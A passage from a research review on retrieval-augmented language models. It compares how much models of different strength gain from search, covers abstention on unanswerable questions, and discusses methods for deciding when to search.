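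A model could score well on another country's guidelines without knowing them. In the study by Wang and Chen, GPT-4o-mini without retrieval was asked only whether evidence supported each American Heart Association recommendation, and it answered correctly for 94% of them. The reported precision of 1.00 suggests that the correct answer was almost always yes. If so, a program that always said yes would have scored higher.

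### Whether stronger models still gain less

Stronger models have usually gained less from retrieved documents on established knowledge. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, documents that helped smaller models with general academic questions did not help GPT-4o, and in the neurology study the quality of the cited sources mattered less for the stronger systems. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 with the same Wikipedia search. Half of their 1,188 questions had no answer because they concerned the future, rested on a false premise or left out necessary details. The table shows six of the nine models.

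| Model | Answerable: correct without search | Correct with search | Unanswerable: abstained without search | Abstained with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% | 54.2% | 60.8% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.3% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5% | 71.7% | 53.5% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% | 71.3% | 52.0% | 48.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| o4-mini | 62.5% | 73.2% | 52.3% | 49.2% |

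With search, the two smallest models gained 19 and 21 points on answerable questions and the other seven gained 10 to 14, so the gap between weak and strong models narrowed.

Xie and colleagues also report that search makes models abstain less often when a question has no answer. Most of the average decline comes from Hermes3-3B, which fell 33 points. The other eight models fell about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 did not decline.

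These studies do not compare the leading models of late 2026 with and without documents on the same questions. The oral-cancer study comes closest with GPT-5, which gained 0.30 on the first set of questions and 0.64 on the second. *The FACTS Leaderboard* separately scores questions that models answer from memory and those they answer with a search tool. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The two sets contain different questions, so these differences don't measure the effect of searching. But even Gemini 3 Pro missed almost a quarter of the facts it had to recall, so documents could still help.

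The size of the gain also depends on which questions researchers choose. According to *DeepStress* (2026), GPT-5 mini correctly answered 61% to 69% of the HotpotQA questions without search, but only 2% of those in BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions. Search could therefore lower its BrowseComp-Plus score by at most two points and raise it by up to 98. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested 11 models on questions designed to limit the use of stored knowledge. The models scored lower than on older tests of web search and their ranking changed, so some of their earlier success probably came from memory rather than search.

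### Deciding whether to search

A system could search only when the model would otherwise be wrong. If it searches on a share *s* of the questions that the model would get wrong and a share *t* of those it would get right, the gain becomes

$$\text{gain}=(1-a)\,s\,f-a\,t\,h$$

Searching every time (*s* = 1, *t* = 1) lowered accuracy by 1.5 points for the model with 90% accuracy. Choosing perfectly when to search (*s* = 1, *t* = 0) would instead raise it by 3 points, and choosing well but imperfectly (*s* = 0.9, *t* = 0.1) would raise it by about 2.3.

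Some commercial models come close to this when the distinction is easy. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's news questions and on only 1% of the widely known facts. The wording of the questions explains part of this success. About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with only one of the 200 other questions. The researchers scored each model from −1 to 1 on how well it recognised when it needed to search. Both models' scores fell from about 0.84 to less than 0.6 on news questions without such a cue.

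Wrong answers are harder to catch when the model is confident in them. In the brain-mapping study, GPT-4 Turbo's confidence was lower on average when it disagreed with the atlas, so low confidence could trigger a search. But with the best prompt, it consistently disagreed with the atlas on seven pairs, and its confidence was about 99% or higher on six of them. A system that searched only when the model's confidence was low would not have searched for those six.

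Developers can also train a model to decide when to search. *AdaSearch* (2025) reports that Search-R1, a model trained to search while it reasons, searches too often, and that penalising each search in training makes models search too rarely. AdaSearch instead trains the decision to search and the answer as separate goals. In the paper's own tests, it made better decisions about when to search than the other adaptive methods and answered more accurately.

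*Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) let a model choose whether to retrieve documents while solving mathematics problems. The model was 6.4 points more accurate than when it reasoned without retrieval, and it was most accurate on problems where it chose not to retrieve. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model can assess its own knowledge. However, the model retrieved more often on difficult problems, so its higher accuracy on the others may only mean that they were easier.

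Asking the model to consider whether it needed help may also have improved its reasoning, even when it retrieved nothing. On the easiest problems, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 86.0%, although the model retrieved documents for only 14.0% of them. If the documents alone caused that gain, almost every retrieval must have turned a wrong answer into a right one.

Unnecessary searches also cost money. Xie and colleagues measured cost as the number of tokens a model processed per correct response, plus a charge for each search, and found that search roughly doubled the average cost. When they raised the number of searches o4-mini could make from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven, while the cost kept rising.

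Deciding well when to search can't make up for using the results poorly. For Pandey's 7B model, choosing perfectly when to search would have turned the loss of 3.0 points into a gain of 6.5, but the model would still have failed on 92% of the questions it couldn't answer by itself.
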